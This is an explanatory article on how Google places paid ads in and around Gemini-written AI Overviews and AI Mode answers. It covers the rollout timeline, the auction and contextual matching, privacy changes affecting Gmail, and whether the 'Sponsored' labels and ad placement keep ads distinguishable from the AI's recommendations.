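# Does Google keep paid ads out of its AI-written search answers?

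## What Google shows, what it promises, and four meanings of "separate"

For most of its history, Google Search answered a query with a ranked list of links to other websites. It still does, but for many questions it now first shows a prose answer, which Google's Gemini AI models write on the spot from material they find on the web. Search advertising is Google's largest source of revenue, and the company sells ads both around these answers and inside them. Google says it keeps the ads and the answers separate. It labels the ads "Sponsored" and denies that buying ads gets a business into Gemini's recommendations. A person could reasonably believe one of these assurances and doubt the other, so it helps to know what ads Google sells, where they appear, and what the company has said about them.

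### Two products and an auction

Gemini writes answers in two parts of Google Search. An AI Overview is a summary with links to sources that appears on an ordinary results page for some queries. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a customised Gemini model produces it together with the ranking systems used for ordinary search. Users cannot switch AI Overviews off, but according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, they can select a "Web" filter after a search to see only text links.

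How often Google shows an AI Overview depends a good deal on how the search is phrased. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them (WashU, 2026). The rate was nearly 65% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for all others. It also varied by topic, with 46.1% of hobby and leisure searches producing one, compared with 7.5% of political searches. Trending topics don't represent everything people search for, so the 13.7% is a rough guide at best. But the gap between questions and other searches is large enough to trust, and it means that people who ask Google for advice in plain language are the most likely to get it from Gemini.

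AI Mode is a conversational interface that people open with a button on the search page. Gemini writes the whole response, and the user can ask follow-up questions. To compose a response, AI Mode may run a batch of related searches on subtopics of the question, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by May 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026).

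Google tells new advertisers that one part of a search results page can hold ads, while the rest holds "organic" results, meaning unpaid links to sites whose content relates to the search. This older term also fits AI answers fairly well. A recommendation is organic if Gemini selected and wrote it without payment from the business it features. That does not make it neutral, because companies work hard and spend money to get search engines to find them.

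Google holds an auction for each search that could carry ads. Advertisers set up campaigns beforehand, stating roughly which searches or products they care about and what they will pay, commonly per click. For each search, Google selects the campaigns that fit and ranks them, mainly by how relevant and useful each ad is to that search, the bid, and a few other factors. An ad with a lower bid can therefore beat one with a higher bid if it fits the search better. AI answers did not change how advertisers pay. Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, said in a late May 2025 interview, Digiday's *How Google is adapting its traditional search ads for AI Mode*, that the pricing models were the ones Google Ads had always had.

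Advertisers also don't buy a spot in an AI Overview specifically. Their existing campaigns enter automatically, and Google's systems decide whether a winning ad goes above, below or within the AI Overview. *About ads and AI Overviews*, a Google help page for advertisers, stated that they can't target the position within it or opt out of appearing there.

### How the ads moved into the answer

In May 2023, Google announced its first experiment with AI answers, called Search Generative Experience, and said search ads would continue to appear in "dedicated ad slots" throughout the page. But in May 2024 it showed advertisers a version with sponsored items in the same box as the AI's text, which Fortune (2024) identified as the new element. In the demonstration, a search on how to get wrinkles out of clothes returned a few household tips, such as hanging the clothes in the shower, with a catalogue-style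 ad for Downy fabric spray beneath them.

Google launched ads inside AI Overviews for mobile users in the United States in October 2024, announcing them in *New ways for marketers to reach customers with AI Overviews and Lens*. On May 21, 2025, Google (2025) extended them to desktop computers in the US and said it was starting to test ads in AI Mode. Outside sources give later dates for the first AI Mode ads. Engadget's *Google brings AI Mode advertisements to more countries* dates their start to November 2025, and Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries* reports data from the analytics firm SE Ranking that also show ads first appearing there late that year. Most likely, the earliest tests reached too few people for outsiders to notice.

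In December 2025 Google extended ads within AI Overviews to eleven more countries without announcing it. Advertisers found out from an edit to a help page, according to PPC Land's *Google quietly expands AI Overview ads to 11 countries without fanfare*. Google then introduced new kinds of ads in AI Mode. PPC Land's *Google unveils shopping ads in AI Mode* describes one for retailers, announced on February 11, 2026. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) introduced two more on May 20, "Conversational Discovery ads" and "Highlighted Answers". Gemini writes part of the ad in both, and a Highlighted Answer appears as an item in a list of AI Mode's recommendations. Taylor told reporters that Google was testing both in the US, according to Marketing Brew.

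Google showed ads in AI Mode only in the United States until October 28, 2026. Luis Rijo, who runs the advertising trade site PPC Land, reproduces most of the announcement by Shashi Thakur, the head of Google's search ads business, in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (2026). He reports that Google was taking the ads to ten more countries and planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom before the end of the year. In the US, it was also launching "multiturn ads", which appear under the answers to follow-up questions.

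Google is now under commercial pressure to earn more from its AI answers. On the same day, its parent company, Alphabet, reported that search revenue growth had slowed to 12% in the third quarter, from 17% in the second. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode was bringing in less ad revenue and that this had affected the result, according to Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*. Google would now scale ads in both products "to more users and more queries". Google acknowledges this pressure to shareholders, but none of this shows that it has let advertisers into the answers.

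The follow-up ads were visible within days. Barry Schwartz, who edits a news site about search, tried AI Mode on November 6 and published his screenshots in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (2026). The screenshots give a fair idea of what a user now sees, and *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes them in detail. Schwartz asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode named five phones with their prices, compared them in a table and asked, among other things, whether he used an iPhone or an Android. Four product cards appeared below the answer under a "Sponsored" label. Schwartz replied that he loved iPhones and asked whether the new folding one needed a case. Gemini recommended a case, listed two of Apple's and mentioned two other makers. A second sponsored row appeared below that answer, and more ads appeared on his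 third and fourth follow-ups.

### Where each kind of ad runs

Google shows ads in different sets of countries for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and ads around an AI Overview appear in many more countries than ads inside one. The table shows where ads were available in November 2026. The AI Mode entries use the availability details in Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads*.

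| Kind of ad | Where Google runs it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below an AI Overview | Every market that has AI Overviews, more than 200 | Follows the ordinary search ad auction |
| Within an AI Overview | United States, Australia, Canada, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore | English only |
| In AI Mode | The same countries except Indonesia | English only; text ads only in Pakistan |
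| In AI Mode, on follow-up questions | United States | No date for other countries |
| Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers | United States | In testing as of May 2026 |

At that point, Google still planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom. AI Mode had reached more than 200 countries and territories by October 2025, as Rijo notes, so people in most of the world use it without ads. Before Google rewrote its help page in October, it also stated there that it did not show ads within AI Overviews for sensitive categories, including alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics.

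### What Google has promised

Google talks about labels more often than any other part of the subject. When it put ads into AI Overviews in October 2024, it said they would keep its "clear and transparent 'Sponsored' label". It made the same promise for the new AI Mode formats in May 2026, and Thakur repeated it that October: "Ads will be clearly labeled as 'Sponsored.'" Google made all three statements to advertisers, on its business blog, though users are the ones who need the label.

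Taylor went a little further in the Digiday interview, saying Google's core principle would be to keep ads "clearly identified and separate from what we call organic content". He also said, "I have no idea how that will evolve over time." The principle is a good short statement of Google's position, but it is vague, because "separate" could refer to where the ad sits, the label on it, or something deeper about how Google produces the answer.

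On October 30, 2025, an interviewer asked Robby Stein, the vice president of product for Google Search, whether businesses that pay for ads get preferential treatment in AI recommendations. "So, it doesn't use ads information," Stein replied, according to PPC Land. He said Gemini uses what is on the web and in Google's own information system, which could include a menu that a restaurant has added to its claimed business listing. Stein also said that "new and novel ad formats" might come and that Google was at an early stage in deciding how ads would appear. His denial was unequivocal, but he made it in an interview, before Google had introduced most of the AI Mode formats it now sells or tests.

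A broader denial dates from October 2026, but its sourcing is less direct. ETV Bharat (2026), in a Hindi news report on the expansion to India, reports Google as saying that paid advertising does not influence the organic answers in AI Mode or AI Overviews. The passages of Thakur's announcement that Rijo reproduces, which make up most of a post of fewer than 200 words, contain no such statement. Google's earlier help page, which covered only AI Overviews, did not address the point either.

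The statement most likely comes from the new version of that help page. Google rewrote the page on the day of the announcement to cover AI Mode, as Search Engine Roundtable confirmed with the company in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews*. The ETV Bharat report closely matches the kind of material Google puts there, including the country exceptions and a worked example about a green swimming pool. So there is no strong reason to doubt that Google made the statement. But the exact English wording matters, and a Hindi paraphrase doesn't show whether Google wrote "influence", "affect" or something narrower.

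### Four things "separate" can mean

Suppose someone asks AI Mode which rain jacket to buy for cycling to work. Gemini recommends three jackets, with a sentence or two about each. Oldmere, an invented jacket maker, has won the auction for an ad on this search. Google could keep Oldmere's ad separate from Gemini's advice in at least four senses, and each kind of separation can fail by itself.

Separation by place means that the ad sits outside the generated answer, not among its sentences or list items. The generated answer is whatever Gemini writes in reply to the query, excluding anything marked as an ad. If Google inserted Oldmere's ad between the second and third jackets on the list, the ad would no longer be separate by place, even if it carried a "Sponsored" mark, used only Oldmere's own words, and Oldmere's advertising had no effect on Gemini's three recommendations. A careful reader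 would lose very little, but a hurried one might mistake the ad for a fourth recommendation.

If the ad is moved to the bottom of the page, well clear of the list, and its mark is removed, it is again separate by place but not by label. Separation by label requires a mark that lets a reader tell the ad from the generated answer wherever the ad appears. Distance alone is a poor substitute because, on a page full of product cards, a reader has no particular reason to think that the lowest row is paid for.

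Separation of authorship holds when the advertiser writes the ad and fails when the model that writes the answer also writes the ad. Suppose Oldmere's ad had its label back and stayed at the bottom, but Gemini wrote the text, explaining to this particular cyclist how the jacket's long back hem would keep the rain off on the way to the office. The placement and label would be honest, but the sales pitch and the advice would have the same writer, and the pitch would answer the user's own question in the same manner as the advice above it. Readers who know it is an ad may still give it more credit than they would give a slogan.

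The last meaning is independence of the answer, which means that Gemini's answer would be the same whoever advertised and whatever they bid. This can fail even when the other kinds of separation hold. Oldmere's ad could stay at the bottom of the page, labeled and in Oldmere's words, while Gemini put an Oldmere jacket at the top of its own unmarked list because Oldmere is an advertiser. Readers couldn't tell from the page, because every visible sign of separation would still be there.

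This meaning needs a slightly more exact statement, because Gemini's answers vary from one run to the next even when nothing else does. Write *q* for the query, including whatever context Google has about the user, *w* for the web pages and other unpaid information available to Gemini, and *b* for the full set of advertisers and their bids. The answer *A* is independent if, for any two sets of bids *b* and *b′*,

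P(*A* | *q*, *w*, *b*) = P(*A* | *q*, *w*, *b′*).

If the answers are independent of the bids, changing the bids doesn't change the chance of any possible answer. Getting two different answers doesn't show that the bids had an effect, since the answers might have differed anyway. Evidence against independence would be a difference in how often Oldmere appears over many runs when only the bids change.

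Holding *w* fixed also excludes an indirect way for money to influence the answer. If Oldmere hires a publicist who gets the jacket into a newspaper's list of the ten best, and Gemini draws on that list, then money has helped Oldmere into the answer without any payment to Google. When his interviewer suggested that companies were now investing in publicity for the AI to read, Stein called it "a good way of thinking about it". Publicity has always been able to influence organic recommendations, and it breaks no promise about ads.

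The answer can also influence the ads without losing its independence. Google chooses some ads based on what the generated answer contains, a practice known as contextual matching, so a resemblance between the two is weak evidence that the ads influenced the answer. In Schwartz's screenshots, the first phone in Gemini's list was the Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8, and three of the four sponsored cards underneath were for Samsung phones from the same line. A single screenshot can't show why. Samsung's spending may have raised the phone's position in the answer, but it is at least as likely that Google matched the ads to the answer, or that Samsung makes some of the best-known folding phones and would appear in any list of them.

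### Which of the four Google has promised

Separation by label is the only one of the four kinds that Google has promised plainly, repeatedly and in writing for both products. People may still not notice the label or understand which items it covers.

Google used to offer separation by place but has since given it up. In 2023 it had "dedicated ad slots", but by May 2025 ads could appear "below and integrated into" AI Mode responses. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google's October 2026 explanation that ads can appear "directly within or alongside" AI-generated responses, in labelled sections. Taylor made his remark about keeping ads separate from organic content within about a week of the announcement that ads might be integrated into responses, so he can hardly have meant that they would always appear somewhere else. On a charitable reading, he meant that ads would have labels and visible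 boundaries.

Google has promised nothing about authorship, and its newer formats depend on Gemini writing part of the ad. Google calls that part an "independent AI explainer" and says its independence builds trust. This wording invites confusion. The explainer may well be independent of the advertiser, in the sense that Oldmere does not dictate it, but it is still part of an ad that appears because Oldmere paid. Its independence also has no bearing on whether the organic answer next to it is independent of ads.

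The remaining meaning is independence of the answer, which is presumably what most people care about most. Stein's statement and the one from October 2026 both address it. Stein denied that Gemini's recommendations use a certain input. The October statement, if ETV Bharat reported it correctly, is a denial of an effect, which is a stronger claim. For example, Google could keep every bid and advertiser's name away from Gemini while it writes, but still have trained the model, over months, towards the kinds of answers that had earned more from ads. Stein's statement would arguably still be true in that case, while the October statement would be false. There is no evidence here that Google does this.

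Stein's answer and the October statement also cover only organic recommendations, which matters more as ads move into the lists. If Gemini would recommend five language apps, but Google shows four of them and a paid one, those four may all be there entirely on merit. The fifth app has lost its place to an advertiser, and neither statement makes clear whether Google would count that as influence.

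## How ads are matched to the question and to the answer

Google says it uses Gemini's answers to help choose which ads to show. Before placing an ad inside an AI Overview, Google compares the ad with both the user's query and the text Gemini has written, and it can do the same in AI Mode. As a result, someone who asks for help with a household problem, without intending to shop, may see an ad for a product that only Gemini mentioned.

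### From question to ad

The fullest account of the process is on Google's help page for advertisers, which Google rewrote in October 2026. According to the July 2026 version, Google shows an AI Overview mostly for questions with "no one right answer", or where it helps to draw on several web pages. It then looks for commercial intent (signs that the person might want to buy something) and for good ads that are relevant to the query. An ad that passes can appear above or below the AI Overview. To appear inside, it must also be relevant to the AI Overview's content. The ads that qualify compete in the auction.

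Google named commercial intent and relevance as examples of its conditions but didn't give a full list. It also wrote that an ad had to be "able to win the auction" and address both the query and the answer, but didn't make clear whether it checks the ad against the answer before or after the bidding. To explain how it chooses between a position above, below or within the answer, it mentioned only "existing signals and systems". According to Search Engine Roundtable (2025), Google's Ads Liaison, Ginny Marvin, said in May 2025 that an ad could appear either around an AI Overview or within it, but not in both places at once.

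Marvin has since said that "the relevance bar is higher in AI Search" than elsewhere, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Marvin Clarifies AI Search and Qualified Future Conversions*. That would follow from having to match ads to both the question and the answer, but Google has published no figures to check this against. She told advertisers in a May 2026 session that Gemini can use the full context of the query and the response to find a better match, according to a write-up by Karooya, an advertising software company. Google therefore uses Gemini models both to write answers and to help pick the ads, but she did not say whether one model does both at once.

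According to Search Engine Journal's reading of Google's newer documentation, an ad in AI Mode can match the search query directly, as on an ordinary results page, or match the question and Gemini's response together.

### Keywords and what Google wants instead

Advertisers have traditionally told Google which searches they want to target by listing keywords. A shop might list "pool vacuum cleaners" and choose how closely a search must match it. With exact match, the search must have the same meaning as the keyword. Phrase match also allows longer searches that include that meaning, and broad match allows anything Google considers related.

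Exact match works poorly for the long questions that tend to produce AI Overviews. Few shops would think of listing "why is my pool green and how do I clean it", and a shop that lists only "pool vacuum cleaners" on exact match has in effect excluded its ads from searches about green water. For most of the time since ads first appeared in AI Overviews, Google did not let exact match keywords trigger ads there. In another session, which Karooya transcribed, Marvin said this was because Google was choosing ads for "a deeper intent" behind the query, so an exact match to the query's words was irrelevant.

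To appear inside the answers, an advertiser had to give Google more control over matching. Broad match gives up the least control, since the advertiser still supplies keywords and Google looks for related searches beyond them. AI Max, a setting for Search campaigns, goes further. According to Google, it combines broad match with "keywordless" matching, which finds suitable searches from the advertiser's existing ads and web pages. Performance Max is a separate, heavily automated type of campaign that runs across Google's services and doesn't depend on keywords. Shopping campaigns use a retailer's product feed, a data file of items, descriptions and prices. All of these give Google more ways to connect an answer about pool debris with a shop that sells vacuums.

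Advertisers keep some control. In AI Max they can exclude web pages, name brands they do or don't want their ads associated with, and restrict ads to people interested in certain places. They can also use Smart Bidding, in which Google sets a separate bid for each auction based on how likely it thinks a sale is. The July help page only recommended Smart Bidding, but Search Engine Journal's account of Marvin's answers that month describes it as a requirement.

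The auction itself may still run on something like keywords, according to Search Engine Journal's *I Helped Build Google's Keyword System. Here's Why It's Becoming Obsolete*. The columnist, an early Google employee who spent a decade promoting its ad system and now works for the ad software firm Optmyzr, says Google generates "synthetic keywords" on the fly from the user's prompt and what it knows about the advertiser's business. A rambling question about cloudy green water might become something like "pool vacuum cleaner" before the bidding starts. The columnist left Google long before AI Overviews existed, so this is an informed outsider's description. It fits a change that Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Alters Search Terms Reporting For AI Queries In Google Ads* reported in May 2026, when Google warned advertisers that the search terms in their reports might reflect its reading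 of a user's intent rather than the words the user typed.

Google relaxed the rule on exact match in the autumn of 2026. *Google tests traditional Search campaigns in AI Mode* (Adegbola, 2026) described a test in early September that let exact and phrase match keywords trigger ads in AI Mode when the user showed clear, direct intent. Until then, advertisers could reach AI Mode only through the automated options or broad match with Smart Bidding, according to *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test* (Rijo, 2026). On October 28 Google extended the new rule to AI Overviews and added it to the help page.

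Google now treats commercial and exploratory searches differently. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews* quotes Google as saying that exact and phrase keywords qualify when a query shows "direct commercial intent", such as "pool vacuum cleaners", but "aren't eligible for contextual matching on broader exploratory questions". Someone who types the name of a product can therefore get an ad that an advertiser aimed at those exact words. Google compares this case to standard search results, which suggests that Gemini's answer has less influence on which ad appears, and possibly none. If someone asks why the pool is green, the ad can come only from an advertiser who has let Google match ads to searches beyond the chosen keywords.

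### A green pool and three advertisers

In Google's own example, a user asks why their pool is green and how to clean it, and the AI Overview suggests testing the water, removing debris or vacuuming. Google considers the query together with those suggestions, detects that the user might go on to buy something, and serves ads for pool vacuum cleaners.

An invented example shows how much can depend on what Gemini happens to write. Suppose three advertisers use broad match, the AI Overview has one ad slot, and Google ranks ads by multiplying each bid by a quality score out of ten. An ad enters this auction only if it fits both the question and the answer.

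| Advertiser sells | Bid per click | Quality | Bid × quality | Fits the question | Fits the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool vacuums | $2.00 | 9 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Algaecide, a chemical that kills algae | $3.00 | 8 | 24 | Yes | No |
| Water test kits | $2.50 | 6 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The algaecide ad doesn't qualify for the slot in the AI Overview, even though its seller has the highest bid and score and algae is the usual reason a pool turns green. The ad doesn't fit Gemini's answer, which covers testing, clearing debris and vacuuming but not chemicals. The vacuum seller wins the slot with 18 points to the test-kit seller's 15, despite bidding less. The algaecide ad could still appear above or below the AI Overview, where an ad only has to fit the question.

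Now suppose Gemini adds a sentence advising the owner to treat the water with an algaecide. The question, bids and quality scores haven't changed, but the algaecide ad now qualifies and wins. If the only advice had been to test the water, the test-kit seller would have had no competition.

The answer's wording can also affect what Google earns. In a textbook search auction, the winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up. The vacuum seller would pay 15 ÷ 9, or about $1.67, for a click under the first answer, while the algaecide seller would pay 18 ÷ 8, or $2.25, for a click under the answer that mentions algaecide.

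Google's actual formula is not public, but it includes more than two factors and may treat relevance to the answer as a matter of degree. If so, a large enough bid might make up for a weak connection, and the algaecide seller's ad might still appear. Google says ads "must" be relevant to the AI Overview, which suggests a minimum standard, but it has never said how high that standard is or how its systems measure relevance.

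### Why a match doesn't show influence

Contextual matching will often make the ad and the answer look coordinated. With *q* for the query, *A* for the answer and *b* for the advertisers and their bids, as before, and *D* for the ad that appears, the process Google describes is roughly

*D* = *f*(*q*, *A*, *b*).

The ad depends on the answer and on advertisers' bids. The answer would lose its independence only if it also depended on those bids, and nothing in Google's description of ad matching implies that it does.

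An ad can match the advice in an AI Overview even when the advertiser had no influence on that advice. In the pool example, suppose Gemini receives no information about bids and mentions algaecide in 40 of 100 answers to the same question. The algaecide ad would appear in those 40 AI Overviews and in none of the other 60. An observer might reasonably suspect from this perfect correlation that the seller had bought the mentions, but Gemini would still mention algaecide in about 40 answers if the seller had not bid.

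The difference between $1.67 and $2.25 gives Google a motive to prefer one answer over another, but that isn't evidence that Google acts on it. The documented process would look the same to a user whether or not it did.

### When the user wasn't shopping

Even if Gemini's answer is wholly independent, contextual matching changes which questions attract ads. In Google's example, a pool owner asked about green water, and the AI Overview suggested vacuuming. Google acknowledges that the query "may not be directly commercial", but it looks for commercial intent in the query and the AI Overview together. It therefore treated Gemini's suggestion as part of the evidence that the owner might want to buy a vacuum.

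Google presents this to advertisers as a benefit, telling them that AI Overviews let ads reach customers in "previously inaccessible moments". It used a similar example when it announced ads in AI Mode in May 2025, in which a person asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources and gets a step-by-step guide, along with an ad for a website builder.

Google can now look for a buying purpose in its AI-written answers as well as in what the user typed. A pool shop using broad match could already advertise on searches about green water, because Google has matched keywords by meaning for years. Such an ad may be welcome, since a person with a green pool probably needs to buy something, and an ad for a suitable product might save them another search.

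This also makes some parts of Gemini's advice more prominent than others. Several companies would pay to advertise next to a suggestion to vacuum the pool, but there is little to sell to someone who scoops the leaves out by hand. Even if Gemini gave the two suggestions equal weight, only the vacuuming suggestion is followed by pictures and prices. The ad doesn't change the generated answer, but the page as a whole draws more attention to remedies that cost money.

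Exploratory questions may also be a growing share of what people ask. Shivani Mohan, who runs data science and user research for Google Search, said in October 2026 that queries were "moving up the funnel", meaning that people are turning to Google earlier, when they are still working out what they need. Search Engine Journal's *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* pairs her remark with Alphabet's same-day statement to investors that AI Mode queries earn less than traditional searches. Contextual matching is an obvious way for Google to earn more from AI Mode queries, because it doesn't need the user to name a product.

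### Follow-up questions

The multiturn ads that Google launched in the United States in October 2026 apply the same method to conversations. Each follow-up question in AI Mode gives Google a new query and a new response to match ads against. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* quotes Google as saying that ads can appear when "a search or conversation has commercial relevance".

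Google's documentation mentions only the question and the AI response as context, and Google hasn't said how much of the earlier exchange its systems use. But the word "conversation" suggests that Google takes earlier exchanges into account. If so, when a person's first question says that the pool is small and above ground, an ad after the third question might reflect that, even if the third question is only about how long cleaning takes.

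Gemini can also influence where a conversation goes. When Barry Schwartz asked about folding phones, AI Mode ended its reply with questions, including whether he used an iPhone, and his next message followed from that. In a long exchange, Gemini's text can therefore affect the ads both by being used to match them and by prompting the user's next question. A good shop assistant would ask similar questions, and there is no sign that Google writes these prompts with advertisers in mind.

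Mohan said that people ask follow-up questions because they are curious about something new, not because the first answer failed. She said Google's data scientists count it against Search when a user has to reword a query. If that is right, Google has little reason to give poor answers to prolong conversations and show more ads. But this is Google's own account of its data, given on a podcast for advertisers. Search Engine Journal cautions advertisers that a longer question or another follow-up doesn't by itself mean that someone is ready to buy.

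### Ads for people who connect Gmail or Photos

Besides the question and the answer, Google can now use the Gmail and Google Photos of people who turn on Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets AI Mode refer to both when it responds. Search Engine Journal's *Google Launches Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* describes its introduction in January 2026 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States, who had to choose to connect their accounts. Google's Robby Stein gave the example of shopping for a coat. AI Mode could note the brands a person prefers, find a flight confirmation for Chicago in March and suggest windproof coats.

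At first Google showed these users no ads. When it made the feature more widely available in March 2026, it told Search Engine Land that this "isn't changing right now", as Search Engine Roundtable recounts. It added that it expected ads eventually to work much as they did for everyone else. Google therefore broke no promise when it began testing ads for people with connected apps in October. Still, the service had no ads when people connected their Gmail accounts that spring.

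Google also changed its privacy policy, effective October 16. For years the policy had said that Google doesn't show personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, that sentence is still there but no longer covers people who choose to share that content with a Google product that carries personalised ads. Connecting Gmail to Search counts as choosing to share it. Google scanned free Gmail accounts to target ads until 2017.

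On a help page for users, Google says ads "will not be based directly on" a person's Gmail inbox or photo library. It also says Search may refer to "summaries, excerpts and inferences" from them to personalise its responses, and may use the same information to show ads. The assurance depends heavily on the word "directly". An inference that someone is flying to Chicago is at least one step removed from the email that confirmed the flight, but an excerpt is part of the email itself.

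Advertisers can't access users' connected accounts. Google says it doesn't personalise ads using sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health, and users can disconnect their apps at any time.

Contextual matching lets the same personal information affect ads in a second way. In the coat example, Google might use its inference about the Chicago trip to select an ad. Even if it didn't, Gemini would already have used the flight confirmation to recommend windproof coats, so an ad matched to that recommendation would also reflect the trip. To keep a person's email from affecting ads at all, Google would have to stop matching ads to personalised answers or show no ads beside them, which was its practice until October.

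### Excluded subjects, opt-outs and reports

Google kept ads out of AI Overviews on certain sensitive subjects, but its list of those subjects ended with "and more", so it was incomplete. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries* reports that Google added the list to its help page in the same edit that announced the ads' expansion beyond the United States. The exclusion appeared under the heading for ads in AI Overviews, and Google placed no such restriction on ads above or below them. A question about mortgages could therefore produce an AI Overview with no ads inside it and a lender's ad directly underneath.

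Search Engine Roundtable and Search Engine Journal both covered the page after Google rewrote it in October, and neither mentioned any change to the list, so the exclusions for AI Overviews most likely still stand. It is less clear whether they extend to AI Mode, which the old page didn't cover. Exclusions matter more there because people can discuss a debt or an illness over many turns. The limits on personalised ads would help only in part. They restrict what Google may use to tailor an ad to a person, but a loan ad could match a question about debt without any tailoring.

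Advertisers can't opt out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, as Rijo's headline on the October expansion pointed out. Before October, they could keep their ads out of AI Overviews by using only exact and phrase match keywords, which couldn't trigger ads there. This no longer works for searches with direct commercial intent, but it still keeps their ads out of contextual matching.

Google also doesn't tell advertisers how their ads in AI answers perform. It groups ads within AI Overviews with other ads near the top of the page as "Top Ads". Search Engine Journal found in November 2026 that reporting hadn't improved as AI Mode expanded. Google adds the views, clicks, sales and costs from AI Mode to each campaign's totals without showing them separately. An advertiser using AI Max can see whether broad match or keywordless matching produced a click, but not whether the click came from an AI answer.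 Google says it is still considering what reporting should look like.

Because of this, advertisers can't measure how often contextual matching places their ads, or in which answers. In early December, an advertiser posted on X about the new exact match rule and, as evidence, reported that ads from their own Search campaigns had appeared in AI Overviews that morning. For now, looking at the results page is the most reliable way to find out.

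## Where the ads sit and whether readers can tell them apart

Between October 2024 and the autumn of 2026, Google moved some of its ads from below its AI-written answers to places among Gemini's own recommendations. Google says it labels them all "Sponsored". A reader who misses that label on a row of ads at the bottom of a page can still guess from the layout that the row is separate, but in the middle of a list, the label may be the only sign that an item is an ad.

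### From below the answer to inside it

Ads are most clearly separated from the answer when they sit in a block below it. The one image Google provided when it launched ads in AI Overviews showed an ordinary shopping ad directly under the organic answer, below a "Sponsored" label, according to Search Engine Land. Google describes such an ad as "within" the AI Overview, even though it comes after all of Gemini's text. Barry Schwartz found the same layout in AI Mode, with sponsored rows under its advice on folding phones. One label covers the whole row, and everything under it is an ad. Google has launched this placement in both products.

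Paid and unpaid listings are closer together in the panel that opens when someone clicks a product in AI Mode's answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Sponsored Stores Spotted in AI Mode As Google Expands Ads* (2026) describes how Glenn Gabe, a search industry analyst, was looking for men's Gap chinos in March 2026 when he scrolled down one of these panels and found a section headed "Sponsored Stores". The paid listing was from Gap itself, at $29.00, reduced from $59.95. Just below it was an unpaid listing for the same trousers, from the same shop, at the same price, according to PPC Land. The heading applies to the shops that sell the trousers, not to why Gemini suggested them, so a shopper who missed it here would have lost nothing. It isn't clear whether Google was testing the section or had launched it.

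In October 2026 Google mixed paid and unpaid products in a single carousel, a row of cards that the user swipes through. A company spokesperson confirmed to Search Engine Roundtable that this was one of its "ongoing experiments with ads in AI Mode". In some screenshots the heading above the cards read "Sponsored" and "All products", and in others only "All products". The site's reporter couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the items under "All products" were ads. Google said that every sponsored listing has its own label. If so, readers can identify the ads by checking each card, but a heading that includes the word "Sponsored" encourages them to rely on the heading instead.

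Google had been mixing ads into ordinary search results since at least October 2023, a practice it calls "dynamic ad placement". In April 2026 it also put ads into the Shopping tab's grid of free listings, which had contained no ads until then. PPC Land reported that sponsored tiles then appeared in the product carousels and grids on ordinary results pages. The AI Mode carousel therefore extends what Google was already doing elsewhere.

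Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, reported a September test of ads that look like normal AI Mode responses, including ordinary text links. The word "Sponsored" above the passage shows where the ad begins, but unless something else marks the end, readers have to work out where Gemini's unpaid text resumes, a difficulty that product cards don't raise. When Schwartz tried a similar search, he got normal ads set apart below the response, so Google was evidently showing the new version to only some people. He thought the text ads looked much too organic, and he doubted that they would attract as many clicks as ads with pictures, because people tend not to click links in AI responses.

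Google announced Highlighted Answers in May 2026 as a test. The format places ads within AI Mode's list of recommendations. In Google's example, someone asks for language apps to use before a trip, and an ad can appear as one of the apps listed. Each ad has its own "Sponsored" label, which covers only that entry. PPC Land points out that the ad's position doesn't distinguish it from the organic recommendations, and Search Engine Roundtable thought the ad looked like part of the answer despite the label. Google describes its new AI Mode formats to advertisers as "directly integrated (while clearly labeled)".

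The same announcement covered Direct Offers, a pilot in which shops show discounts to people who are comparing products. Google wrote that these offers would now "naturally surface in the AI Mode response". It mentioned the "Sponsored" label for Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads but not for the offers, though its general promise to label ads presumably applies to them.

Other companies kept ads further from their answers at that point. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared what the large AI companies had published about their ads as of May 2026. OpenAI put ads below ChatGPT's responses and described them as visually separated. Microsoft also put ads below Copilot's responses, with a line explaining how the ad related to the conversation. Qiu and Mei concluded that the major systems, including Google's,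 preserved a visible boundary between ads and answers. But for Google they relied on its documentation for AI Overviews, and their conclusion fits a row of ads under an answer much better than it fits a Highlighted Answer.

### A coffee maker in the middle of the list

On May 25, 2026, Juozas Kaziukenas, a New York entrepreneur who follows the advertising industry, posted a screenshot on LinkedIn. He had told AI Mode, "I want to buy a new coffee maker." Gemini explained how to choose one, citing outlets such as the food site Serious Eats. It then listed some models, with an ad in the middle of the list.

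According to PPC Land, the ad had a picture, name, price, star rating and shop, just like the recommendations before and after it. The only difference in the layout was a small "Sponsored" label by the card. Kaziukenas wrote that the listing "looks like the rest of the results if not for a small 'Sponsored' tag".

This case is hard to judge because the label Google had promised was there. Kaziukenas noticed the label, but he is used to looking for ads. The screenshot can't show how many people who just wanted a coffee maker would have noticed it.

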